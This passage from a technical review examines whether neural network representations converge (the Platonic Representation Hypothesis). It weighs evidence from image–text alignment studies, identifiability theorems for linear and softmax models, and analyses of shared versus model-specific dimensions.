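The correlation for the long captions did not change after calibration. It remained nearly as high for the shortened versions, so Herbst and colleagues attribute the weak trend on Wikipedia to noisy captions rather than short ones. On the long captions, agreement also correlated with accuracy on science questions (0.73), but not significantly with accuracy on school mathematics. Huh and colleagues had reported that models that agreed more with DINOv2 scored higher on mathematics. Herbst and colleagues suggest that agreement reflects factual knowledge about the world, which images also contain, more than reasoning.

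Their results make it plausible that agreement still grows with some kinds of capability, but don't refute Koepke and colleagues. The 21 models range from the early BLOOMZ to recent ones, and the correlation can be high even if agreement has levelled off among the best models. With only 21 models, the 95% confidence intervals are also wide, from about 0.32 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.66 and from about 0.03 to 0.74 for the correlation of 0.46, so the apparent advantage of the better captions could be chance. Both studies cover only models whose activations researchers can record, which excludes the leading commercial systems.

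Changing the training objective can also increase agreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) trained a text model of 109 million parameters on the texts that accompany 940 million web images. Instead of predicting the next word, the model learned to predict the representation of one view of its input from another. Its agreement with image models was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than 600 times its size. Training on texts about images probably helped, but when the paper compared objectives on identical texts, predicting between well-chosen views gave the highest agreement in nearly all cases. Agreement with image models is therefore a poor measure of general capability, since nobody would expect the small model to be more capable than Qwen2.5-72B.

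### Where the disagreement lies

A score of 0.16 or 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how high it could reasonably be. Koepke and colleagues used the agreement between two good image models as a ceiling. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models on ImageNet photographs, for which Gemini had written captions of up to 500 words. The ImageNet categories let them measure agreement within and between kinds of object.

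| What they compared | Image-text agreement as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| All images, linear CKA | 83–92% |
| All images, RSA | 51–58% |
| Images within one category, RSA | 77–85% |
| Category averages, RSA | about 84% (0.79 against 0.94) |

CKA mostly reflects the directions of greatest variation, while RSA reflects the order of all distances. The difference between the first two rows therefore suggests that image and text models share a broad layout but order many individual distances differently. In another test that supports this, RSA between image and text models fell from 0.75 to 0.55 when Koepke and colleagues included all directions of each representation instead of only the three strongest. Agreement between models of the same modality hardly changed as directions were added, so the weaker directions are not just noise.

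Koepke and colleagues go further and say that the models organise the fine structure within categories differently. The table doesn't support this. If the models disagreed mainly within categories, the share of the ceiling should be lowest there, but it is 77–85%, about the same as for category averages and much higher than for all images together.

The overall RSA may be lower than both of its apparent parts because the models disagree most about how individual images relate to images from other categories. With 1,000 categories, fewer than one in a thousand pairs of images come from the same category, so the overall RSA almost entirely reflects distances between images from different categories. The category averages also compare different categories, but averaging removes whatever is peculiar to each image. For example, an image model might place a photograph of a dog on a beach fairly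 close to photographs of boats, because of the sea and sand, while a language model places its caption closer to captions about other pets. Mehrer and colleagues saw a similar effect in networks that differed only in their initial weights, whose shared variance doubled when they averaged the images of each category.

This explanation is untested, and the percentages are uncertain because they depend on which pair of image models sets the ceiling. The RSA between two image models was about 0.95 within a family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3. An image-text RSA of 0.55 is 58% of the first figure but 67% of the second. The ceiling within categories may also be lower than the ceiling for all images, so 77–85% of it could still be a modest score. The evidence supports the claim that disagreement is greatest in the detailed arrangement of individual images, but it does not show that this detail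 lies mainly within categories.

The cause of the gap is also uncertain. Longer captions increased the agreement, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues infer that the remaining gap exists because the models organise information differently, not because the text lacks information. But even a 500-word caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and Gemini may have had little of importance to add after the first 200 words. The language models might also lose the extra detail when they represent a caption as a single vector. They would still agree with one another because they would have lost the same details.

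Herbst and colleagues found mutual kNN scores above 0.3 between separately trained image and text models on two datasets with human-written captions, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same modality. The text models had been specially trained to produce useful vectors for whole texts. CLIP and SigLIP 2, whose image and text networks were trained to match each other, scored lower than these separately trained pairs. A low score therefore doesn't prove that two representations are badly matched for practical purposes. Reducing the representations to about 100 dimensions preserved most of the overlap, but stronger compression made it collapse, so the overlap depended on more than a few broad directions.

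### Links across the whole collection

Gröger et al. compared neighbours locally and distances globally, so both the scale and the property being compared changed at once. You et al. separated the two changes by measuring, in addition to mutual kNN, the overlap between the two models' spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. Like mutual kNN, this measure compares which items are linked and ignores the lengths of the links, but each tree extends across the whole collection.

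On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap also rose with model size after calibration, and it closely followed mutual kNN (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. conclude that models converge globally as well as locally on which items are related, and that the important distinction is between relations and distances.

The distance test gives less weight to shared links whose lengths differ, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. A 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.91 when τ = 1, 0.39 when τ = 0.1, and almost nothing when τ = 0.01.

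| Strictness | Score kept by mutual kNN | Score kept by tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test necessarily gives lower scores unless the distances match exactly, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The trend with model size also weakened for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. Noise may contribute to the weaker trend for trees, because if a tenth of the 1,023 links are shared, the score at τ = 0.01 amounts to the weight of only about six links. Mutual kNN compares ten times as many neighbours, so noise is a less likely explanation there. The pattern was the same when the researchers used cosine similarity, estimated distances along the curved surface on which the data seem to lie, or compared video with text.

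Shi and colleagues object that spanning trees are less global than they seem, because every tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In network D from the earlier example, the tree joins the dog to the wolf and the jellyfish to the squid, and a third link joins the land animals to the sea animals. Only the third link adds information beyond the nearest neighbours. In the pretrained image and text models, about 88% of the links that two trees shared were nearest-neighbour links.

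Nearest-neighbour links made up 84–85% of each tree, so they would be expected to dominate the shared links whatever the models had in common. Their 88% share of the shared links is therefore less damaging than it first appears. From these figures, the other links were roughly three-quarters as likely to be shared as the nearest-neighbour links were. Shi and colleagues also found that the overlap of these other links exceeded chance in at least 93% of the pairs. But they found no clear increase in this overlap with model size, which You and colleagues would need for their claim of global convergence. Many of the other links probably join small groups that lie close together, so even these links may reveal little about the collection as a whole.

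Shi and colleagues also checked whether the two kinds of model agree on the order of all distances and differ only in scale, as networks D and E do. If so, a single increasing curve should convert one model's distances into the other's. In the typical pair, such a curve explained at most about an additional 0.1% of the discrepancy beyond what a straight line explained. Image and text models therefore disagree about which of two distances is larger, not just how much larger it is.

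### What is settled and what is disputed

All five teams accept that image and text models share more neighbours than chance would produce when a neighbourhood covers about 1% of the collection, and that, in the original setup, this overlap rises with the size or capability of the older language models. None found close agreement on distances. The evidence is less independent than five studies might suggest, because all of them used the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs for at least part of their work, and three relied mainly on BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. A peculiarity of those captions or models could affect all their results.

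They still disagree on three points:

- Whether the global arrangement converges. Gröger and colleagues found little evidence for it, You and colleagues claim it for links but not for distances, and Shi and colleagues consider the question open.
- Whether low agreement at fine scales counts against convergence. For Koepke and colleagues it does, because a shared representation would have to match in detail. The Aristotelian hypothesis requires only shared neighbourhoods, but doesn't specify how small they have to be.
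- Whether the trend continues. The levelling off on Wikipedia captions may come from the language models, the captions or a fixed image model.

A more decisive test would use several image and language models of increasing size, detailed captions written by people, and a gallery of at least a million items. The researchers would choose the layers and decide how to treat extreme activations before seeing any scores, then report agreement at several neighbourhood sizes. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, agreement should rise at every neighbourhood size, including the smallest, as the models grow. A rise only in the broad neighbourhoods would mean that the models are converging on which items are roughly similar, but not on finer distinctions.

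## Why equally good models can differ: results from theory

The comparisons of image and text models don't settle whether better training would make the models agree on the distances between inputs, or only on which inputs are neighbours. Theory can answer part of this by showing which properties of a representation the training task determines. A representation is identifiable if the model's outputs determine it. In neural networks they almost never determine it completely, so theorists ask which transformations can change the representation without changing the outputs. If these are only rotations and reflections, two models with the same outputs must have the same distances between inputs, but if they include every invertible linear transformation, the distances can differ.

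### One function with two sets of distances

The two-layer linear networks of Braun and colleagues are enough to show the difference. Suppose that one of them receives network A's vectors for the dog, the wolf and the jellyfish as its inputs. With semicolons separating the rows of a matrix, let its weights be

W₁ = (1, 0; 0, 1), W₂ = (1, 0; 1, 1).

This W₁ passes the inputs on unchanged. Now replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where

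Q = (2, 3; 1, 1), Q⁻¹ = (−1, 3; 1, −2), W₂Q⁻¹ = (−1, 3; 0, 1).

| Photograph | Hidden vector before | Hidden vector after | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 1) | (11, 5) | (4, 5) |
| wolf | (4, 2) | (14, 6) | (4, 6) |
| jellyfish | (1, 5) | (17, 6) | (1, 6) |

The wolf's distance from the dog has grown from 1 to 3.2, and its distance from the jellyfish has shrunk from 4.2 to 3, so its nearest neighbour has changed. The two networks still give the same output for every possible input. CCA would rate their hidden representations as identical, but CKA, shape distance and mutual kNN can all detect a difference.

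### Equal predictions in classifiers and language models

Most classifiers and language models turn their last hidden vector into probabilities with the formula

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where f(x) is the hidden vector for input x, g(y) is a learned vector for the category or token y, and the sum covers all possible outputs y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such models assign the same probabilities to every output for every input, an invertible linear transformation converts the hidden vectors of one into those of the other. The proof takes three steps.

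1. For any two outputs a and b, both models have the same log ratio of probabilities. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves f(x) · [g(a) − g(b)] = f′(x) · [g′(a) − g′(b)].
2. If the hidden vectors have M dimensions, M pairs of outputs give M such equations.
3. If the M differences between output vectors are linearly independent in both models, one can solve the equations. The solution is f′(x) = A f(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input.

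The third step's requirement, called the diversity condition, can be met only if the model has at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has too few, because it has 1,000 categories and its last hidden layer has 2,048 dimensions.

This theorem supports a weak form of convergence, since it rules out nonlinear differences between models with identical predictions. Roeder and colleagues also report that trained models came closer to this linear relation with more data, larger networks or longer training. But A can stretch distances, as Q did. The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer, and it requires exactly equal probabilities, which separate training runs never produce.

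### Nearly equal predictions

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that two models' representations need not be nearly linearly related even if their predictions are nearly equal, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Suppose a model places its categories around a circle, with each image's hidden vector close to the direction of its category, and a second model places the same categories in a different order. Lengthening the output vectors g(y) without changing the hidden vectors makes both models almost certain of the same answers. In the paper's simulation, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the two models' hidden vectors never exceeded 0.001, so the hidden vectors remained almost unrelated.

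This can happen because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose one model assigns a photograph probabilities of 99.89% for truck, 0.10% for automobile and 0.01% for ship, and another model swaps the last two. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.002. Yet the ratio of automobile's probability to ship's is 10 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, and Roeder and colleagues' proof relies on these ratios.

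The paper restores the connection with a stricter distance between predictions, which compares log probabilities without weighting them by how likely the outputs are. One of its main terms is the largest value, over the outputs y, of

SDₓ [ log p(y | x) / σ_y − log p′(y | x) / σ′_y ].

SDₓ is the standard deviation across inputs. σ_y is the standard deviation of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) for a fixed reference output y₀, and σ′_y is the same quantity for the second model. If the whole distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. This bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.0005 for a representation with M = 1,000 dimensions. The theorem therefore shows which kind of closeness would be sufficient for similar representations, but it's unlikely to guarantee anything about a large model.

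In the paper's experiment with CIFAR-10, two networks with two-dimensional hidden vectors had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but ordered the categories differently. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. The experiment shows that networks that perform equally well can have different representations, but it doesn't show this for networks with nearly equal predictions, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave little room to place every category near all the categories it resembles. In another experiment, with simple artificial data, wider networks had more similar predictions and representations, which fits Huh and colleagues' capacity argument.

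### Noise, weight decay and generalisation

Outputs don't determine Q, so something else must determine it for distances to agree. Braun and colleagues work out which requirements would do so in two-layer linear networks.

Test error depends only on the product W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged, so good performance on new data does not constrain Q. Input noise with variance σ² raises the expected error by (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖², which also depends only on the product. This limits Huh and colleagues' argument from many tasks in such a network, because more tasks may determine the product but can't determine how the network divides it between its layers.

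Noise in the weights has a different effect. With suitably scaled noise in both layers, the part of the extra error that varies between solutions is proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where W₁X contains the hidden vectors for all inputs. For the network in the example, this is 63 + 3 = 66. After the change by Q, it is 703 + 11 = 714, so the second network is far more sensitive to disturbances of its weights, although it computes the same function. The lowest value that any network with these outputs can reach is about 27, and all networks that reach it have the same distances between the three photographs.

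Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights, also removes the freedom to stretch distances. It favours the solutions with the smallest ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², which all share one set of similarities. Robustness to weight noise generally produces a different set. Two networks with the same outputs can therefore have different similarities, even if each network's similarities are completely determined.

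Nonlinear networks can also represent inputs differently while producing the same outputs. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then changed its weights so that the hidden vectors of 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digits for the training set. In another test, they rescaled neurons, duplicated them or added useless ones without changing the network's function. The altered networks made no more test errors than the originals, but their errors rose faster when noise disturbed the weights.

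These results describe which solutions exist but not which ones training finds. The digit network's representation reflected the task before the researchers altered it. If training favors robust or small weights, that could explain why real networks look more alike than the theory requires.

### A proof of perfect convergence

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, argue that ordinary training has such a preference. They study networks of the form

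output = M_O W_D ⋯ W₁ M_I x,

in which training changes the D matrices W but leaves M_O and M_I fixed. The fixed matrices stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may differ in depth, in width and in their fixed matrices. They may also see different versions of the data, as long as an invertible linear transformation converts one version into the other. Almost all the solutions with the lowest error have mismatched representations, for the same reason as in the example with Q. Ziyin and Chuang prove that training nevertheless selects solutions in which every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, up to rotation and uniform rescaling.

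The proof rests on the noise of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights in finite steps, each based on a few examples. Earlier work had shown that SGD approximately minimises

average error + η · average ‖gradient‖²,

where η is the learning rate and the gradient measures how strongly the error on one example responds to the weights. Stretching one layer and compressing the next leaves the first term unchanged but alters the second. Among solutions with equal error, SGD should therefore drift to those that balance the gradients of neighbouring layers, and in this model the balance determines all the similarities. If this is right, convergence has a different cause from any that Huh and colleagues proposed.

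The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- Every trained layer is linear and has at least as many neurons as the rank of the function to be learned.
- The labels contain random noise that affects every output direction and does not depend on the input. If the network's remaining errors do depend on the input, the best solutions no longer match.
- The two versions of the data contain the same information. Photographs and captions don't, and Ziyin and Chuang cite a finding that models trained on unrelated data show no alignment.
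- Training reaches the lowest point of the combined objective, in the limit of a very small learning rate and without weight decay.

The last condition excludes much of current practice, because developers of large models commonly use weight decay. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive how the two pressures compete in a deep network with ReLU neurons:

η (Gᵢ − Gⱼ) = 4γ (‖Wᵢ‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖²).

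Gᵢ is the average squared gradient of layer i, and γ is the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, the gradients of all layers must be equally large, and without the effect of SGD, the weights of all layers must be equally large. When both act, training settles between these two conditions.

Weight decay seems to produce agreement in one theory and destroy it in the other because the two theories make different assumptions about the networks' inputs. Braun and colleagues give every network the same inputs, and weight decay then leaves only one possible set of similarities. Ziyin and Chuang allow each network its own version of the inputs. In the simplest case, if one network's inputs are twice as large along one direction, the smallest weights that produce the same outputs also double the squared distances between hidden vectors along that direction. Weight decay can therefore make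 runs of one recipe agree while preserving differences between recipes.

Ziyin and Chuang's proof shows that perfect convergence is possible, but it is weak evidence that real networks approach it. They call the alignment observed so far rather weak. Their model also predicts that all layers within one network match, but the layers of trained image classifiers often differ clearly from one another.

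### Runs that keep their starting point

Shi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion for a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. They first study gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow never changes the quantity

C = EEᵀ − WᵀW,

so an imbalance between the two layers at the start remains at the end. If the imbalance along some direction is λ, training ends with squared distances along it stretched by a factor of (λ + √(λ² + 4))/2. With λ = 0 the factor is 1, and with λ = 1.5 it is 2. Two runs with independent random starting weights almost certainly have a CKA below 1, however much data they receive. Weight decay removes the difference, as does tying the layers so that W is always Eᵀ.

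In simulations close to gradient flow, none of 48 pairs of runs met the criteria for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay, tied layers or very small starting weights, agreement was reliable with 4,096 or more training examples.

The disagreement with Ziyin and Chuang comes from the step size. *Neural Thermodynamics* argues that conserved quantities such as C are a poor guide to SGD because finite, noisy steps change them. Shi and colleagues agree that finite steps change C, but when they trained the last layers of image classifiers with momentum, a common form of gradient descent, the imbalance added about five times as much to the difference between runs as it did under gradient flow. Weight decay removed this extra difference in distances. Realistic steps alone therefore did not make these runs converge, though the classifiers do not meet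 the assumptions of the convergence proof.

### Two objectives, one order of distances

A second theorem by Shi and colleagues concerns two contrastive objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss. In an idealised model with finitely many possible observations, the two learners come to agree on the order of all distances as their samples grow, but not on the distances. If D is a squared distance for the InfoNCE learner, the corresponding one for the spectral learner is

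2(1 − exp(−D / 2t)),

where t is a constant called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become about 0.79 and 1.73, so the second is 2.2 times the first instead of 4 times. The InfoNCE learner is the one that Huh and colleagues used to derive their candidate for the common representation. Their endpoint therefore depends on the objective even in an ideal world with unlimited data, unless one counts only the order of distances.

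Simulations of the idealised model confirmed the theorem, but exact agreement on the order among eight test inputs required about 17 billion examples.

Shi and colleagues recorded predictions in advance and tested them on trained networks using CIFAR-5m, a large collection of images similar to those in CIFAR-10. The results contradicted several of the predictions.

- They expected runs without weight decay to agree unreliably on neighbours. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed.
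- They expected small starting weights to make runs trained with momentum agree about as reliably as weight decay does, but the small weights fell short.
- They expected the two contrastive objectives to produce the same order of distances. With 500,000 images, all 64 pairs disagreed even on neighbours. An increasing curve removed only 15% of the discrepancy that a straight line left, compared with 100% in the ideal case.

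In the first failure, the networks were more alike than predicted, and in the third they were less alike. Weight decay made runs agree in the trained networks, so the theorems identify real mechanisms, but they can't yet predict how similar two networks will be.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* uses a looser model, in which each representation is a weighted sum of directions for an object's attributes, plus noise. All networks share the list of attributes for each object, but not the weights or directions. If each object has few attributes, their directions are nearly perpendicular and there is little noise, two objects with enough attributes in common will be close in every network. The distances and exact neighbours can still differ between networks. For example, if the weights vary by a factor of two, an object that shares three attributes with a photograph can be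 closer to it than one that shares ten. This fits the coarse agreement between image and text networks, but the model assumes that all networks have the same attributes.

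## Reading partial overlap as a shared core plus a model-specific remainder

Two networks with a similarity score of 0.5 may differ somewhat in everything they represent, or they may agree almost perfectly on one part of it and have nothing in common in the rest. The core-and-remainder reading assumes the second. It divides a representation into a shared core, made up of the dimensions that are predictable from other models, and a model-specific remainder. This would explain why the same models can look nearly identical on one measure and mostly different on another.

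### Predicting one network from others

A dimension in this sense is a direction in activation space. A neuron without a counterpart may therefore still be a mixture of shared dimensions. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, measured how widely image networks share their dimensions:

1. Record a layer's activations for 72,128 photographs and find their principal components. Each component is one dimension.
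2. Take another 872 photographs and set a fifth of them aside. On the rest, find the weighted sum of a second network's activations that best predicts the dimension, with a penalty on large weights.
3. Predict the dimension for the photographs set aside, and compute the correlation r between the predicted and actual values. Do this for each fifth in turn and average the results.
4. Repeat with every other network as the predictor. The median of the correlations is the dimension's universality.

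The predictor combines layers from throughout the second network, so a dimension can count as shared even if it appears at different depths in the two networks. The result need not be symmetric, because a large network could predict everything in a small one and also represent much more.

Chen and Bonner applied this to 20 copies of an 18-layer residual network with different random seeds, 19 ImageNet classifiers with different architectures, and nine ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks, such as classification and solving jigsaw puzzles. In all three sets, universality ranged from about 0 to about 1, but most dimensions were near 0 and few were near 1. Most dimensions were unshared even among the copies, so much of the remainder seems to be specific to one training run, not to an architecture or a task.

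The method probably overstates the remainder. The regression learned from only about 700 photographs, while the networks averaged from about 1,800 dimensions (in the copies) to 7,900 (in the classifiers with different architectures). With far more predictors than examples, the regression could easily miss a weak relationship. Taking the median also hides partial sharing. A dimension that all transformers have and all convolutional networks lack would score low in a set where transformers are the minority.

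### Three shared dimensions out of a hundred

How much two models overlap depends on whether one counts dimensions or weights them by variance. Suppose that two representations have 100 dimensions each and a total variance of 1. Three dimensions are identical in both and together hold 80% of the variance, or about 0.267 each. The other 97 hold about 0.0021 each and are unrelated. With unlimited inputs, only the three shared dimensions contribute to the numerator of linear CKA:

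CKA = 3 × 0.267² / (3 × 0.267² + 97 × 0.0021²) ≈ 0.998.

The two representations look almost identical, although 97% of their dimensions have no counterpart. If λ_d is the variance of dimension d, r_d the correlation with which the other model predicts it, and D the number of dimensions, one can summarise the overlap in two ways:

variance-weighted overlap = Σ λ_d r_d² / Σ λ_d = 0.80,

dimension-weighted overlap = (1/D) Σ r_d² = 0.03.

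CKA is even higher than the variance-weighted figure because it squares the variances. A shared dimension has about 129 times the variance of an unshared one, so CKA gives it nearly 17,000 times the weight. The shape distance is arccos 0.8, or about 0.64. Networks D and E had the same shape distance, although they differed only by a stretch and shared all their dimensions.

Mutual kNN with k = 10 would fall as the collection grew, while CKA would stay at 0.998. In a large collection, many inputs lie close together in the three shared dimensions, so the other 97 determine which ten are nearest. The image and text models that Koepke and colleagues studied agreed most on their three strongest directions and may be a milder case of this pattern.

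Chen and Bonner's universal dimensions tend to be the components with the most variance. But the relation is loose, and some of the ten highest-variance components were no more universal than components with much less variance.

### A remainder that isn't small

In a larger survey, the model-specific dimensions were as important to the geometry as the shared ones. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories. For each model, they computed a table S of similarities between all pairs of photographs from the activations just before the output. They then approximated it as

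S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has 50 columns without negative entries. Each column is a dimension that gives every photograph a loading, such as a high one for animals and zero for furniture. Mahner and colleagues paired the dimensions of every two models one-to-one and averaged each dimension's squared cosine similarity with its partners. After permutation calibration, 0 means chance and 1 a perfect match.

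The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Independent runs of the same model gave a median ceiling of 0.84. These were presumably runs of the factorisation, since most published models exist in only one trained version. The most universal dimensions reached 64% of that ceiling, so even the shared core matches only approximately.

People who looked at the photographs with the highest loadings on each dimension found no common theme for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped photographs by what they showed. But removing a model-specific dimension worsened the approximation of S about as much as removing a universal one, and the correlation between universality and importance was 0.01.

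The two remainders differ, so this need not contradict Chen and Bonner's result. There are thousands of principal components, and most have very little variance. A factorisation into 50 parts leaves out most of this weak structure, so the model-specific dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found belong to the main structure of each representation. Models that share a core can evidently still differ in large parts of their geometry.

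The average universality of a model's dimensions was almost uncorrelated with its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) and its number of parameters (0.08). This counts against a simple version of the Platonic hypothesis, but the test is indirect. Huh and colleagues expect strong models to resemble other strong models, and an average over all 162 models, including weak ones, could hide such a trend.

### The match with brains

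The shared dimensions are also the ones that best match brain data. Eight people had viewed the same 872 photographs while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measured activity across their visual cortex. Chen and Bonner predicted each network dimension from these recordings, as they had from other networks, and correlated the two sets of prediction scores.

| Networks | Dimensions | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | The same, controlling for component rank |
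|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Different architectures | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Untrained, different seeds | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Comparing only components of similar rank removes about half of the relationship in the trained networks. The untrained networks have the highest correlations, but their shared dimensions match the brain far less well than those of trained networks. These dimensions mainly reflect simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness, which random filters pick up from any photograph.

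When Chen and Bonner kept only a network's ten or even five most universal dimensions, its RSA score with the brain hardly fell, and in the trained networks it rose slightly. But RSA, like CKA, can stay high after the loss of many weak dimensions that carry information, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Repeating the test with the ten strongest components would show how much of the result is due to universality.

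Mahner and colleagues found the same tendency in recordings from two macaques and in human judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out. The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of the human choices and the less universal half predicted 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The remainder is therefore less predictive, but it still has some relevance to how people see objects.

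Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, developed a method for choosing stimuli on which models agree to different degrees, and applied it to language and vision. They concluded that networks match brains because high-performing networks and brains converge on the same representations.

A match with the brain makes it more likely that the core reflects something about the visual world, but it can't show that the remainder is meaningless. A network may represent useful properties that people don't represent or that fMRI is too coarse to detect.

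### Is the remainder noise?

A conference session on the universality of representations, CCN's *Community Event* (2025), asked whether networks also have unshared features that reflect their architecture, objective or learning rule, and which tests would settle the question. The simplest alternative is that the unshared dimensions are noise, meaning accidents of training that do nothing for the task. "Noise" can't mean random variation between measurements here, because a trained network normally gives the same activations each time it receives the same photograph. Chen and Bonner suggest that many unshared dimensions could be left over from the initial weights.

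Language models provide some evidence for accidents of this kind. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* compares language models with models that turn texts into vectors, and finds that the two kinds agree more on the neighbours of common words than on those of rare ones. The trend is consistent with an error that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so that a word four times as common would have half the error. The error of an average shrinks with more data in the same way. On this account, more training text would remove part of the remainder. But rare words also differ from common ones in other ways, such as having more specialised meanings, so frequency may not be the only cause.

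Other results suggest that some of the remainder is useful. The weak directions that Ding and colleagues deleted from BERT correspond to the 97 in the worked example. They helped a classifier judge sentiment, though nobody checked whether other models shared them. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues gained accuracy by combining differently trained models, which also suggests that one model had useful information that the other lacked or used differently.

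### A boundary or a gradual decline?

Sharing may also decline gradually, with no point at which a core ends. Both surveys found scores at every level between their extremes. If the k-th most shared dimension had a universality of 1/√k, a cutoff of 0.5 would give a core of four dimensions and a cutoff of 0.1 would give a core of 100, but neither size would correspond to a boundary in the network.

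This seems to be true of brains. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024) reports that the variance of activity in the visual cortex follows a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that people share these dimensions, including many weak ones. If networks are similar, a study with more photographs would find that part of what looks model-specific is shared. Michael Bonner is an author of all three studies, so they aren't fully independent, and a finding about brains may not apply to networks.

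However, intermediate scores don't rule out a sharp boundary. Principal components are chosen by variance, regardless of what other models share, so one component can mix shared and unshared directions. A component that takes half its variance from a shared direction and half from an unshared one would have a universality of about 0.71, even if every direction were either fully shared or not shared at all. Canonical correlation analysis avoids this problem because its results don't depend on how much variance each direction has. If the shared core had a sharp boundary, the correlations on held-out images would stay near 1 for a few directions and then drop abruptly.

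The best sign so far of a boundary between the shared core and the remainder is that brain similarity rises steeply among the most universal dimensions of trained networks, but almost linearly in untrained ones. This bend in the curve is much weaker evidence of a boundary than a gap would be, and the current evidence fits a gradual decline in universality better.

### Whose core?

How universal a dimension is always depends on which models are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all share a dimension for red-pixel count, which would therefore get a high score. Their untrained networks also have universal dimensions, but only among themselves. When Mahner and colleagues compared untrained networks with trained ones, the scores were close to the lowest possible.

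Mahner and colleagues tested how much their results depend on their choice of images and models. When they replaced the photographs with cluttered scenes, the ranking of the models by universality stayed largely the same, with a correlation of 0.81. When they left out whole families of models, the correlation was 0.83. These checks show that a model with many universal dimensions on one set of images tends to have many on another, but they don't show that the dimensions are the same.

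The universality score also depends on which kinds of model are most common in the survey. The 25 networks trained on tasks such as removing noise and estimating depth had low universality, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12. Since most of the other models had learned to recognise objects, these low scores may only reflect that the 25 were in the minority. In a survey made up mainly of depth estimators, object categories might be the model-specific part. The core is therefore best understood as what conventional vision models share when they process photographs of everyday things.

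### Removing the remainder

Each of these readings leads to a different expectation:

| Reading | Expected observation |
|---|---|
| Core and meaningful remainder | canonical correlations drop abruptly, and accuracy falls without the remainder |
| The remainder is noise | accuracy stays the same without the remainder |
| Gradual decline | canonical correlations fall smoothly, however many images one uses |
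| The core depends on the choice of models and inputs | another set of models or images gives a different core |

The readings can be partly true at once. Sharing could decline gradually, for example, and the least shared dimensions could still be useful.

Testing whether the remainder is stable within a model is necessary but not sufficient. A dimension that changes completely when a photograph shifts by one pixel is probably noise, but the dimensions of an untrained network can also be stable without reflecting any learning. It is therefore more important to test whether the remainder helps with the task.

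To test whether the remainder contains anything the model has learned, researchers could identify the core on one set of images and train two simple classifiers on another, one using the core alone and one using both the core and the remainder. If the remainder improves accuracy on new images by more than the same number of dimensions from an untrained network would, it contains something learned. Researchers could then replace the remainder with its average inside the network to see whether the network uses it. Repeating the experiment with several seeds per training recipe could separate what one run happened to learn from what an architecture or objective reliably produces.

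## How much divergence each convergence claim can tolerate

If part of every model's representation is unique to that model, the distances between inputs won't all match across models, but the models may still share high-level concepts. So whether a difference counts against convergence depends on what is supposed to match.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as convergence on one representation "up to some transform". If the transform can be any one-to-one function, the hypothesis rules out almost nothing, because any two networks that give every input a different vector would count as converged, even before training.

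### What would contradict each claim

| Claim | What has to match | What would contradict it | What it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platonic Representation Hypothesis | similarities between all inputs, in the limit | as general-purpose models grow, their distances stay a fixed amount apart on inputs with the same information | any difference between today's models |
| Universality of features and circuits | features and the weights that connect them | one kind of model reliably learns a feature or circuit that an equally good kind lacks | different numbering or mixing of neurons |
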